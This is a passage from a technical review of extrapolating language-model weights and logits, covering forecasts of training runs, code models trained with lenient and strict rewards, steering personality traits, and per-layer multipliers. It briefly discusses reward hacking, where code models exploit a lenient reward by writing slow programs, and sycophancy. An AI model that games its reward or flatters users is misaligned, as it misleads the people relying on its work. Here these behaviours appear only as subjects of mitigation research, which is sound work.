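| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.3 | 29.5 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.8 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 28.3 |

NExt with 250 steps scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO with 400. It took 37.5% fewer steps, and measured time fell by a similar share, from 18.7 to 11.7 hours for the three-billion-weight model. The comparison with LoRA at 250 steps best isolates the effect of the jump, because both methods use the same type of training and the same number of real steps. NExt scored 1.3 to 3.7 points higher than LoRA.

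In this test, each linear method scored below ordinary GRPO with the same number of steps on three of the four models, so extrapolating was usually worse than continuing to train. This is the closest thing to a failed replication of AlphaRL, whose own tests showed large gains when extrapolating from a similar share of a training run. The two sets of tests used different models, and Chen and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens while Cai and colleagues allowed 20,480. AlphaRL was also the weakest of the four forecasting methods on MATH in tests by Wei and colleagues.

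Further training does not always make up for a bad jump. When Chen and colleagues hid the most recent change from the network, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 16.5% after the jump and only 18.6% after 100 more steps of training. Ordinary LoRA training would have brought it to 20.3%.

Chen and colleagues see these results as evidence that forecasts need a non-linear model, whereas Wei and colleagues found a straight line sufficient. They disagree partly because they are predicting different things. NExt predicts a component whose direction can change from one checkpoint to the next, while RELEX predicts only a single number along a fixed direction, which is easier. Wei and colleagues discuss NExt but did not include it in their comparison, so it is unknown which method works better.

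*GradReason* (2026) has a language model write the forecasting program. The language model can replace the program every ten epochs, and the program may use anything in the run's recorded history but no training data.

### Results outside mathematics

Most of these tests used mathematics and Qwen models, so it is unclear how widely the methods work. AlphaRL has the broadest evidence, including tests on GLM and Llama models and on Kuhn poker, a simplified game with a three-card deck. For the poker test, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by having it play against itself, then measured how often it beat a Gemini model. AlphaRL raised the win rate from 43% to 59% when applied to the checkpoint at 40% of the run, and from 52% to 64% when applied at 60%, compared with 65% after full training.

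The only forecasting evidence for code is the mixed LiveCodeBench results from re-grounding. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated code models with different rewards and found that the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat until the output collapsed, but their extrapolation does not forecast a later stage of any run.

Some evidence suggests that NExt's results transfer to other subjects. After training on mathematics, its models scored about as well as 400-step GRPO models on MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to biology. NExt also helped when RLOO or REINFORCE++ replaced GRPO, although in one of the four cases it beat the 400-step run by only 0.2 points.

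### Catching up with a longer run and beating the best one

A forecast can be useful because it matches a longer training run with less compute. There is much weaker evidence that a forecast can beat the best model that training can produce.

Re-grounding beat ordinary training at every fixed budget in the table. But elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report an ordinary RLVR model that scored 41.9% on AIME 2024, 31.4% on AIME 2025 and 88.0% on MATH-500, all slightly above the best re-grounded scores. Re-grounding therefore got close to that level sooner but did not pass it.

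RELEX also gained almost nothing over full training on MATH. Its highest scores for the three models, across all windows and target steps, were 71.7%, 85.6% and 88.0%, against 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% for full training, which Wei and colleagues had continued until accuracy levelled off. Its average over six benchmarks was higher than that of full training for two models and lower for the third. For the two models where it was higher, the comparison was with the last checkpoint of the run, and an earlier one might have scored higher.

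NExt's small lead over 400-step GRPO is weak evidence about the best achievable score, because ordinary GRPO was still improving and had gained between 0.9 and 2.2 points from step 250 to step 400. AlphaRL is designed to match the fully trained model's accuracy, so any gain beyond that would be accidental. Its forecasts did score higher than the fully trained model on several individual benchmarks, mostly by about two points or less. The largest margin was on MATH-500 after the poker training, where the forecast made from the first 60% of the run scored 81% and the fully trained model scored 77%.

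*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) sets a stricter test by requiring a model built from two checkpoints to beat the most accurate checkpoint in the recorded run, without further reinforcement learning or extra computation at inference. One checkpoint is chosen for its accuracy and the other for giving shorter answers at competitive accuracy. Either may come first in the run, so the line between them need not point towards later checkpoints.

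## Extrapolating between two models trained with different rewards

In the paired design, extrapolation follows the line through the weights of two models whose training differed in one respect, such as the reward. The aim is to take a behaviour further than either training run did, rather than to reach a later stage of one run.

Zheng and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory (not the group behind ExPO) ran the most detailed test of this design, using competitive programming.

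### Rewards that tolerate slow programs

Programming contests set time limits, so a correct program can still fail by running too long on large inputs. A reward based only on small tests gives a slow program the same credit as a fast one.

In each setting, Zheng and colleagues trained six models from the same starting checkpoint on the same problems. The reward counted only tests whose input was shorter than a limit, which ranged from 100 characters to a million across five runs. The sixth run had no limit. A program earned 1 for passing every test that counted and 0 otherwise. They did this with a 32-billion-weight model in three settings (reasoning alone, reasoning with a Python tool, and work in a terminal) and with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that used reasoning alone.

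Every evaluation used the full set of tests, and most evaluations were on the 123 hard problems of LiveCodeBench. The tests ran from the smallest input to the largest, and the first failure determined the failure label. Exceeding the time or memory limit counted as a resource-limit failure, and a wrong answer or a crash as a correctness failure. Output that the grader could not read counted as a format error.

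Stricter tests changed how the models failed, but hardly changed how many problems they solved. These are averages over three seeds for the larger model, using reasoning alone:

| Tests that counted in training | Solved, whole benchmark (%) | Resource-limit failures, hard problems (%) | Correctness failures, hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs up to 1,000 characters | 61.7 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
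| All tests | 61.6 | 8.7 | 49.0 |

A slow program may also be wrong, so the two kinds of failure could overlap. To check, the researchers reran the slow programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model judge those that still did not finish properly. Between 5 and 32% turned out to be wrong, but the trade-off remained.

One problem is to find where horizontal bars come to rest as they fall through a grid. The most lenient and the strictest tool-using models both began with a fast single-pass method that gave wrong answers. In the attempts Zheng and colleagues print, the lenient model eventually switched to simulating the fall step by step, while the strict model kept revising the single pass. The lenient model solved the problem in all five attempts, and the strict model never solved it.

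### Moving past both models

Let λ = 0 be the lenient model and λ = 1 the strict one. Models between them reproduced the trade-off that had otherwise taken six training runs to trace. In the tool-use setting, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to λ = 1.5. Over the same range, resource-limit failures kept falling and correctness failures kept rising, both beyond the levels reached in any training run. So extrapolation can move a model's behaviour past both trained models without raising its average accuracy.

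Format errors limited the usable range of multipliers. At more extreme values, the model often ran out of tokens before submitting a program, and the solve rate dropped. The trend was clearest when the model worked in a terminal. With reasoning alone, the results were more scattered and worsened at less extreme multipliers. The smaller model had a narrower usable range, and most of its failures below λ = −1 were format errors.

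The penalty formula for preference training suggests why the solve rate stayed flat. Suppose each model were the best possible one for its reward, with the same KL penalty. Combining their log-probabilities with weights 1 − λ and λ would then give the best model for a combined reward:

(1 − λ) × lenient reward + λ × strict reward

| Program | λ = −0.5 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
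| Passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes only the small tests | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Fails the small tests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing λ changes only the reward for a correct but slow program. Past λ = 1 that reward is negative, so a slow program scores worse than a wrong one. As slow programs become less likely, their lost probability goes to fast and wrong programs in proportion to how likely each already was. If the model almost never finds a fast solution to a problem, nearly all of that probability goes to wrong answers.

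This is only an analogy, because the runs used no KL penalty and the extrapolation took place in the weights. Zheng and colleagues make a similar argument about partial credit. They rewarded programs according to how large an input the programs could handle, and the resulting models fell on the same trade-off curve.

They present extrapolation as a way to suppress reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward. A developer would train one model with a deliberately loose reward to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from that model past one trained with a strict reward. In their tests, this suppressed slow programs, but on hard problems it mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. It also needs an extra training run, which took about 4,600 GPU-hours for the tool-using model.

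### Faster correct programs

Some of the correct programs did get faster. Zheng and colleagues compared the strict model with the model at λ = 2 on 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, timing the programs on the five largest tests. The extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27.

On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, the extrapolated model's program was faster 71% of the time, and the average speedup was 1.30. This larger figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the slow problems include some on which the strict model happened to write an unusually slow program, and a new attempt by any model would tend to be faster.

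A language model then compared pairs of programs in which the extrapolated version was at least 5% faster. It attributed 47.9% of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure, and 32.7% to faster input and output or other constant savings.

The speedup does not mean that λ = 2 gives a better model overall. This value is outside the range where the solve rate stayed flat, and the comparison excludes every problem that only the strict model solved.

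### Pooling models along the line

The set of problems a model solves can change a lot even when its solve rate stays flat. Of the 123 hard problems, 24.4% were solved at every multiplier, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% (58 problems) at some but not others.

Some of this turnover is luck. The researchers sampled ten programs per problem at each multiplier. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of the ten succeeds, a model with a 10% chance of success per program will solve it in only about 65% of sets of ten. That problem would be solved at some multipliers and not at others even if λ had no effect.

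Neighbouring models, however, differed less than distant ones in which problems they solved, which luck alone would not explain. Of the problems that at least one model in a pair solved, both solved more than 80% when the models were neighbours and about 55% when they were furthest apart. This overlap also fell steadily with distance among models between λ = 0 and 1, where output had not begun to break down.

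Combining models can make use of these differences. The best single model solved 66 of the hard problems, a pool of interpolated models solved 79, and adding extrapolated models raised the total to 88. But a larger pool also gets more attempts, so Zheng and colleagues gave five pooled models the same total number of attempts as the best single one. The pool with extrapolated models improved pass@250, the chance that at least one of 250 programs is correct, by 3.3%, which is at most about four problems.

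They chose the pool on the same benchmark, so this figure is an upper estimate. When they reused pools on the hard problems of a newer LiveCodeBench release, pooling helped only if they generated many programs and could submit many of them, but contests usually allow few submissions. On the original benchmark, the pool was still about two points ahead when they used the public example tests to narrow 250 programs to one submission.

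### Where the difference lies in the network

The weight difference between the two code models was spread almost evenly over all 64 layers except the first two. It was also far from rank-1, since the ten largest SVD components in each layer accounted for only 10 to 19% of its squared length.

AlphaRL's results showed that a small part of an update can still produce most of its effect. Zheng and colleagues do not report whether a few components of the difference between their two models would be enough to shift the balance between slow and wrong programs. Part of the spread may also be noise, because subtracting two runs cancels the drift they share but combines their random movements.

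When the researchers swapped blocks of layers between the two models, the middle 32 layers reproduced the whole change in failures, while the first 16 and last 16 made little difference. Eight of the middle layers produced about half of the change. Extrapolating only the middle layers might therefore have the same effect with less risk of format errors, but the researchers did not test this.

### A pair that gained little

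Zheng and colleagues produced another pair by training the seven-billion-weight model in two ways. One run used ordinary GRPO, which favours getting a single attempt right, and the other rewarded success in at least one of eight attempts. Interpolation again gave a smooth trade-off, this time between accuracy on one attempt and success within 100 attempts. Extrapolation helped little, and both measures got worse at λ = −0.5 and λ = 1.5.

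Pooling attempts from several models still helped, but most of the gain came without extrapolation. Five models with 200 attempts each beat a single trained model with 1,000 attempts by 3.5% on all problems and 5.4% on hard ones. Including an extrapolated model, at λ = −0.2, added only about 0.5% on the hard problems.

It is unclear why extrapolation helped so little here. The runs differed in training stage as well as reward, so the direction between their weights reflected both differences and was less clean than in the main experiment. The smaller model had also tolerated less extrapolation in the main experiment.

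### Driving scenarios: two ways past a pair

The choice of line made a large difference in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system generates dangerous traffic situations for testing self-driving software. Preference training produces two experts from a model that predicts how vehicles move. The aggressive expert's score gives a weight of 0.9 to causing collisions or near misses and 0.1 to realistic driving, and the realistic expert's score reverses these weights. Both training runs rank any path that leaves the road below every path that stays on it.

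Interpolating between the two experts gave smooth control over aggression. Against a car that replayed its recorded route, the share of scenarios ending in a collision rose from 16% to 50% to 76% as the weight on aggression went from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Extrapolating directly along the line through the experts, to weights below 0 or above 1, failed.

Nie and colleagues could still go further by adding the experts' updates to the base model. Write θ_base for the shared starting weights, and Δ_adv and Δ_real for the updates that produced the aggressive and the realistic expert. The direct line is

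θ_base + λΔ_adv + (1 − λ)Δ_real

Extrapolating to λ = 1.5 adds 1.5 times the aggressive update and subtracts half of the realistic one. Giving each update its own coefficient allows the aggressive one to grow without subtracting the realistic one. For example, θ_base + 1.5Δ_adv leaves the realistic update out, and θ_base + 1.5Δ_adv + 0.5Δ_real keeps half of it. Models built this way reached higher rewards with lower realism penalties than mixtures of the two experts.

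Nie and colleagues' explanation is that each update approximates the gradient of its reward, so adding more of it acts like another training step. The overlap between the experts may also matter. Their updates were less than 90 degrees apart, and both runs had taught the model to stay on the road. Moving along the direct line keeps this shared part at its trained size, however large λ becomes, while larger positive coefficients can strengthen it.

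In the earlier example, moving along the line through the two siblings left the first weight at 1.2. Extrapolating from the parent through either sibling, with λ = 1.5, would move it to 1.3.

The version that worked for driving is therefore closer to ExPO than to the paired design. The same reasoning may also explain why the solve rate stayed flat in the code study. If the lenient and strict runs share most of what makes a model good at programming, extrapolating along the line between them does not make the model better at it.

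### Styles and character traits

Pairs of models can also come from supervised fine-tuning on contrasting examples. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA towards both extremes of five styles, such as formal and informal or polite and impolite. Along the straight line through each pair, many of the style scores kept changing predictably until λ reached about −1 or 2. Beyond that, the scores became erratic and the models rapidly got worse at predicting ordinary text.

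That range is wider than the one for driving, but the two ranges are hard to compare because one unit of λ here is the distance between the two sibling models, which varies from pair to pair.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, trained models for high and low levels of five personality traits, but extrapolated each one from the shared starting model instead of between the high and low models. Traits kept strengthening up to λ = 2, the largest value tried, while instruction-following scores stayed stable. The models trained for low and high agreeableness scored 1.33 and 4.69 on a five-point scale. Scaling the updates widened this range to 1.1–4.9, though the scale leaves little room for larger gains. When Sun and colleagues added several traits at once, instruction following suffered once the multipliers summed to more than 2.

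Contrastive weight steering combines a pair with a shared starting model. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a forum post, describes how the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers that show a trait and another on answers that show its opposite. They then added a multiple k of the difference to the original model:

θ_original + k(θ_trait − θ_opposite)

This path runs parallel to the line through the pair. If the two updates were exact opposites, the original model would be the midpoint of the pair and the path would lie on that line, with λ = k + 0.5. Adding the whole difference (k = 1) would then correspond to λ = 1.5. When Liang and colleagues used this construction with DPO, k = 1 was about the best amount.

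The researchers compared weight steering with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. Weight steering was better at reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and it changed the content of answers as well as their tone. They also took a model trained never to refuse mathematics questions and steered it towards refusing harmful requests. Weight steering worked even when those requests were phrased as mathematics problems, but activation steering based on the same refusal examples did not.

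The post compares weight steering with only one kind of activation steering and checks for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. A commenter describes an informal replication in which weight steering beat a carefully written prompt but scored below eight methods that act on internal signals.

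## Extrapolating outputs instead of weights

Weight extrapolation changes a model once, before anyone uses it. The same arithmetic can instead be applied to outputs during text generation. This leaves both original models unchanged and combines their logits, the scores they give each possible next token.

### Combining the logits of two models

At each step, the starting model and the fine-tuned model read the same text and each produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. If z0 and z1 are their logits, the extrapolated logits are

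z0 + λ(z1 − z0)

The computer turns these into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs both models again. As before, λ = 0 corresponds to the starting model and λ = 1 to the fine-tuned one.

Suppose a model solving a mathematics problem has three possible next tokens: "so", "wait" and a symbol that makes no sense there. Fine-tuning changes their logits from 3.0, 1.0 and −4.0 to 2.6, 2.0 and −2.0.

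| λ | Logits (so, wait, stray) | "so" (%) | "wait" (%) | Stray symbol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0, 1.0, −4.0 | 88.0 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2.6, 2.0, −2.0 | 64.1 | 35.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.2, 3.0, 0.0 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 0.3 | 49.8 | 49.8 |

At λ = 2, "wait" becomes the most likely token, which may be where training was leading. By λ = 5, the stray symbol is as likely as "wait" because its logit rose fastest, even though it was still very improbable after fine-tuning.

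Combining logits requires keeping two models in memory and running each once per token. According to Liu and colleagues, this doubles the usual decoding time and memory. For a model with eight billion weights in a 16-bit format, the weights alone take up about 32 gigabytes instead of 16. A weight-extrapolated model needs no more memory or computation to run than the original, and developers can train it further. However, combining logits allows λ to change from one user or prompt to the next without anyone building a new model.

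### Contrastive decoding

An older method also subtracts one model's scores from another's. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" from the same family, rather than two checkpoints of one model. (This is a different Li from the one who studied token reweighting.) Their score for a token is

log p_expert − log p_amateur

The aim was to improve open-ended writing, such as continuing a news article or a story. Always choosing the most likely text makes language models repeat themselves, and small models do this more than large ones. Subtracting the score of the small "amateur" model penalises the habits that are strongest in that model. Human evaluators compared the resulting text with text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws tokens at random from the most likely candidates. They judged the first more coherent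 2.6 times as often as the second.

The two formulas are closely related. Apart from a constant, logit extrapolation gives each token the score

log p1 + (λ − 1)(log p1 − log p0)

where p0 and p1 are its probabilities under the two checkpoints. The first term keeps the fine-tuned model's own preferences in play. Contrastive decoding ranks tokens by the difference alone, which is where logit extrapolation ends up as λ grows without limit.

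Used alone, the difference can favour nonsense. In one example from Li and colleagues, the expert assigned the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the amateur's probability was so much lower that this token had the largest difference of all. They therefore consider only tokens whose expert probability is at least a tenth of the highest. In the three-token example, this would rule out the stray symbol and leave "wait" with the largest difference.

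Logit extrapolation has no such built-in safeguard. If the two models in the "NetMessage" example were checkpoints, and both gave the best alternative a probability of 50%, the nonsense token would become more likely than that alternative at about λ = 2.8. The outputs of two checkpoints of one model usually differ much less than those of a large and a small model, so this problem should start at larger multipliers.

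The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The amateur paired with the 13-billion-weight expert had only 125 million weights, so running it added very little. EpiCoDe, which applies contrastive decoding on top of weight extrapolation, has to run two models of equal size.

### Decoding-time realignment

Liu and colleagues' method, decoding-time realignment, uses logit extrapolation to imitate a change in the KL penalty. Setting λ = 2 corresponds to halving the penalty, as derived earlier.

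Their main test of λ above 1 used a model that summarises Reddit posts, trained with a penalty of 0.1. They tried λ = 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalties of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and had a larger language model judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The extrapolated models beat the trained one. Models retrained with the weaker penalties also improved, so the original penalty had been too strong. Extrapolation had made this visible without retraining.

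Elsewhere, the usable range of λ was narrower. In one task, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any. In Liu and colleagues' example, the model no longer invented points at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. In another example, Zephyr-7B refused to help make a fake credit card at both λ = 1 and λ = 10, but by λ = 10 its words had begun to run together.

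Zephyr-7B also gained little from extrapolation. Liu and colleagues scored it on MT-Bench at every λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and λ = 1 was about the best. This fits ExPO's very small MT-Bench gain on the same released model. Zhu and colleagues extrapolated outputs to λ = 2 after DPO and likewise found large gains for some models and losses for others.

Developers who don't want to run two models permanently can use combined logits to find a promising λ, then retrain once with the corresponding penalty. Liu and colleagues did this with Zephyr-7B, using λ = 0.5 to preserve its mathematical ability. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original.

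### A gain over standard RLVR

*Not All Steps are Informative*, the first version of Wang, Wu and colleagues' (2026) paper on linear training dynamics, proposed extrapolating logits to predict later stages of RLVR. Here, λ depends on the training steps in the same way as for weights.

The current version compares the results with standard RLVR, using checkpoints from DeepScaleR, an openly released training run for a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model:

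| Benchmark | Standard RLVR (%) | Extrapolated logits (%) | Relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 41.9 | 44.6 | 6.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 6.3 |
| MATH-500 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.9 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| Average | 44.8 | 46.7 | 4.2 |

The 4.2% average gain is relative to the baseline, or 1.9 percentage points. This is still better than periodic re-grounding, which only came close to this standard model. But Wang and colleagues don't state which checkpoints or target step they used, or how they chose them. If they picked the target by its scores on these benchmarks, the gain is somewhat inflated. Each extrapolated answer also took twice the computation, and the standard model got no extra computation in the comparison, such as a second attempt.

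The LiveCodeBench baseline looks odd because standard RLVR scores 17.9% here but between 27.1 and 28.6% in the re-grounding experiments, where the model was no better at mathematics. Wang and colleagues give no reason, but a mislabeled metric would explain the gap. The current version of the paper describes both sets of scores as averages over four attempts, but the first version reports the same re-grounding numbers as pass@4, which is normally higher because it counts a problem as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds.

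The arithmetic supports this. All the LiveCodeBench scores in both tables fit a test of 210 problems with four attempts at each. On such a test, a pass@4 score must be a whole number of problems out of 210. Seven of the eight re-grounding scores meet this condition, but neither score in the table above does. The re-grounding scores are therefore probably pass@4, which would mean the two baselines are not comparable.

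### The opposite result from early checkpoints

Wei and colleagues included logit extrapolation in their tests of RELEX, and it was the weakest forecasting method on MATH for all three models (accuracy in %):

| Model | Before RLVR | Logit extrapolation | Weight extrapolation | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 64.9 | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 79.2 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
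| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 81.8 | 87.2 | 88.5 |

"Weight extrapolation" here means simply extending a straight line through the weights of two checkpoints. Averaged over all six benchmarks, combining logits scored 3.0 to 3.6 points lower than weight extrapolation. Combining logits may not have improved on the last checkpoint it used. RELEX's forecasts for step 100, only 25 steps past a 75-step window, all scored higher on MATH than the logit forecasts.

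The two studies asked the method to do different things:

| | Wang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a model already trained to reason | pre-trained models |
| Checkpoints | from a long run, steps not stated | from the first 15–20% of a 500-step run |
| Target | past the point where training stayed stable | a later stage of the run |
| Baseline | standard RLVR, perhaps weakened by instability | a run continued until accuracy levelled off |
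| Longest answer | 32,768 tokens | about 4,000 tokens for the smallest model, 16,000 for the others |

The distance of the extrapolation is the most likely cause. If Wei and colleagues drew the line from step 0 through step 75 or 100 and aimed for step 500, λ was 6.7 or 5. A line between two late checkpoints of a long run could extend past the end of stable training with a much smaller multiplier. For example, going from step 0 through step 1,000 to step 1,400 requires only λ = 1.4. Late checkpoints also give a steadier estimate of the direction, because more of the random movement has averaged out.

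The baseline may also account for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that late RLVR suffers from overfitting or entropy collapse, and that extrapolating from earlier checkpoints avoids these problems. If their standard model had already begun to decline, part of the gain could have come from choosing an earlier checkpoint. Wei and colleagues had to match a run at its plateau, which is a harder test for a forecast made from the run's first steps.

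Starting from a pre-trained model could make output extrapolation worse. Early RLVR may change how such a model formats and ends its answers, and the logits for the tokens involved could rise quickly and then level off. A straight line fitted to their early values would keep raising them after that point.

None of these differences explains why weight extrapolation beat logit extrapolation by 3.6 to 5.5 points on MATH within the same study. Wei and colleagues describe both methods as using two checkpoints and the same formula. If the checkpoints and target were also the same, the gap must come from what happens inside the network when its weights change. Normalization layers, which keep internal signals at a steady size, may limit the effect of moving the weights too far, and extrapolated logits have no such limit. Running both methods on one long training run, with several pairs of checkpoints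 and several targets, would show how much the gap depends on how far they extrapolate.

### Extrapolating only at some tokens

Most of what a model writes may not need extrapolating. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba had a pre-RLVR model write solutions to AIME 2024 problems and replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Replacing tokens that RLVR had made much less likely, about 10% of all tokens, was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Choosing tokens by how uncertain the model was, or by how much the two models' predictions differed overall, took more replacements, and choosing them at random worked far worse.

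The team therefore extrapolates the log-probabilities only at tokens that seem critical to the reasoning, and reports higher accuracy without further training. The method leaves other tokens unchanged, where a large λ could do harm but little good. The method still requires running both models.

They also found that the tokens whose probability RLVR raised most tended to be unlikely under both models. A plausibility cut-off that discards every improbable token, as contrastive decoding does, would remove junk but might also remove some of the rare tokens that training had started to make more likely.

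### Using logits to check how straight the line is

Combining logits also gives a way to examine weight extrapolation. Away from λ = 0 and λ = 1, the two methods agree only if logits change in proportion to the weights, so where they agree closely, the model's logits change almost linearly with λ.

Suppose that, as the weights move along the line, one token's logit follows 1 + 0.5λ + 0.1λ². It is 1.0 in the starting model and 1.6 in the fine-tuned one, so logit extrapolation uses 1 + 0.6λ instead. The difference between the two is 0.1λ(λ − 1):

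| λ | Logit after moving the weights | Extrapolated logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.275 | 1.3 | −0.025 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The difference is too small to notice halfway between the models, but at λ = 6.7 it is about 150 times as large and multiplies the token's odds by roughly 45. Close agreement during interpolation is therefore weak evidence of linearity far beyond θ1.

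The measurements are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found that logits changed almost perfectly linearly with the training step, but they measured this on checkpoints from real runs, not on extrapolated ones. Over the longer distances in the RELEX tests, the two methods gave clearly different results. Weight extrapolation came close to full training, so its success can't be explained by logits continuing to change linearly.

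Liu and colleagues tried both methods on Zephyr-7B, with λ up to 2, and combining logits worked better than combining weights, so curvature does not always make extrapolating weights the better method. Even when the two methods agree, extrapolation may not help, because both can make a model worse in the same way. Comparing the two sets of token probabilities on the same text is a better test of linearity than comparing benchmark scores, because two models can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

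## Choosing the distance and judging the gain

Choosing λ takes a search, and the way researchers run that search affects how far anyone should trust the gain.

### Searching on held-out prompts

If a program can check the answers, accuracy on held-out prompts can guide the search. For open-ended chat, Zheng and colleagues used a reward model in their ExPO search.

They began with large steps and then narrowed the range. For the model with 20% of the full DPO training, the search went as follows:

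1. λ = 3 beat the trained model and λ = 5 did not, which put the peak between 1 and 5.
2. λ = 2 and λ = 4 both scored below λ = 3, which put it between 2 and 4.
3. λ = 3.5 beat λ = 3, and they stopped there.

This works if the score has a single peak along the line, because the peak must then lie between the two neighbours of the best value tried. Noise can still misrank two close candidates, so a very fine grid adds little.

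A multiplier that worked for one model may not suit another, even if both were trained with the same algorithm. Zheng and colleagues tried λ from 1.1 to 1.5 on models that another group had trained from two SFT models, one based on Mistral and one on Llama 3. For SimPO, a relative of DPO, the best λ was 1.1 on Mistral and 1.4 on Llama 3. For KTO, no value in the range helped on Mistral, but 1.4 helped on Llama 3.

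When forecasting a training run, one chooses a target step instead, and λ follows from it. Finding a good target also takes a search. Wei and colleagues targeted about step 500 in RELEX's main forecasts, where they knew accuracy had levelled off because they had already trained that far. Someone using RELEX to avoid the full run would not know which step to target.

### Choosing which run to extrapolate

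The best trained model is not always the best one to extrapolate. Zheng and colleagues repeated the 20% run with three optimizers and scored the results with the reward model:

| Optimizer | Reward at λ = 1 | Best λ | Reward at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad | 3.42 | 16 | 6.25 |
| AdamW (default) | 4.37 | 3.5 | 6.08 |
| RMSprop | 4.88 | 1.4 | 5.08 |

Extrapolation reversed the models' ranking, so keeping only the best model at λ = 1 would have discarded the two better starting points for extrapolation.

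Answer length before extrapolation gave a better hint of how much a run would gain. Zheng and colleagues list 12 short runs that differ in length, data order, learning rate, number of epochs or optimizer. The three whose answers averaged under 300 tokens gained between 1.7 and 2.8 reward points from extrapolation. The other nine averaged 323 tokens or more, and none gained more than 0.5. Length may just reflect how far training had already gone. All 12 runs also started from one SFT model, so the 300-token threshold won't carry over to other models, but comparing answer lengths takes almost no computation.

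### Giving each layer its own multiplier

Extrapolation need not stretch every part of the network equally. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, let the multiplier grow with depth. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the RLVR work.) In a network with L layers, layer ℓ gets

λ_ℓ = a + b(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

so the first layer gets a and the last gets a + b. The reasoning is that early layers detect general features, which fine-tuning mostly disturbs, while later layers hold what is specific to the task.

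In its main use, LiNeS keeps the last layer's update at full size and shrinks the updates to earlier layers. The tests used CLIP models, each fine-tuned on one of eight image tasks. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the model's own task from 48.3% to 90.5% but lowered accuracy on the other seven from 48.3% to 38.0%. With LiNeS, accuracy was 90.3% on the model's own task and 48.0% on the others. On a larger set of 20 tasks, models with LiNeS applied kept 99.8% of their fine-tuned accuracy and 97.9% of the original model's accuracy on other tasks.

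Two other experiments used multipliers above 1. In the first, Wang and colleagues averaged 70 fine-tuned CLIP models with their pre-trained parent, fixed the first layer's multiplier at 1 and searched for b. ImageNet accuracy rose from 79.99% to 80.47%, compared with 80.17% for the best single multiplier. For the greedy soup, a single multiplier did not improve accuracy, while LiNeS improved it by 0.15 points.

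The second experiment merged two versions of Llama 2 trained with reinforcement learning to summarise posts, one for human preference and one for faithfulness to the source. Multipliers rising with depth from 1 to 2 improved the trade-off between the two rewards for every mixture. However, the same reward models were used for training and for scoring the summaries, so the test could not reveal over-optimization. It also did not test a uniform multiplier of 1.5, which would show whether the improvement came from varying the multiplier with depth or only from the larger average distance.

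LiNeS needs no gradients. As with ordinary extrapolation, a search on validation data can set its one or two hyperparameters.

### Learning the multipliers by gradient descent

In *Knowledge Composition using Task Vectors with Learned Anisotropic Scaling*, Zhang, Albert and colleagues went further with a method called aTLAS. The scaling is "anisotropic" because each block of parameters, such as a weight matrix or bias vector, gets its own multiplier in each task vector. The smallest CLIP model has 12 layers with 12 blocks each, so there are 144 multipliers per task, or more than a thousand for eight tasks.

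A grid search cannot cover that many settings, so aTLAS learns them by gradient descent on labelled validation images. When eight task vectors were added, average accuracy rose from 70.1% with one searched coefficient to 85.0% with learned ones, using the same validation sets. The learned multipliers were much larger in the deeper layers, which supports the LiNeS rule. Learning multipliers for the weight matrices alone gave 84.2%, so most of the benefit came from those matrices.

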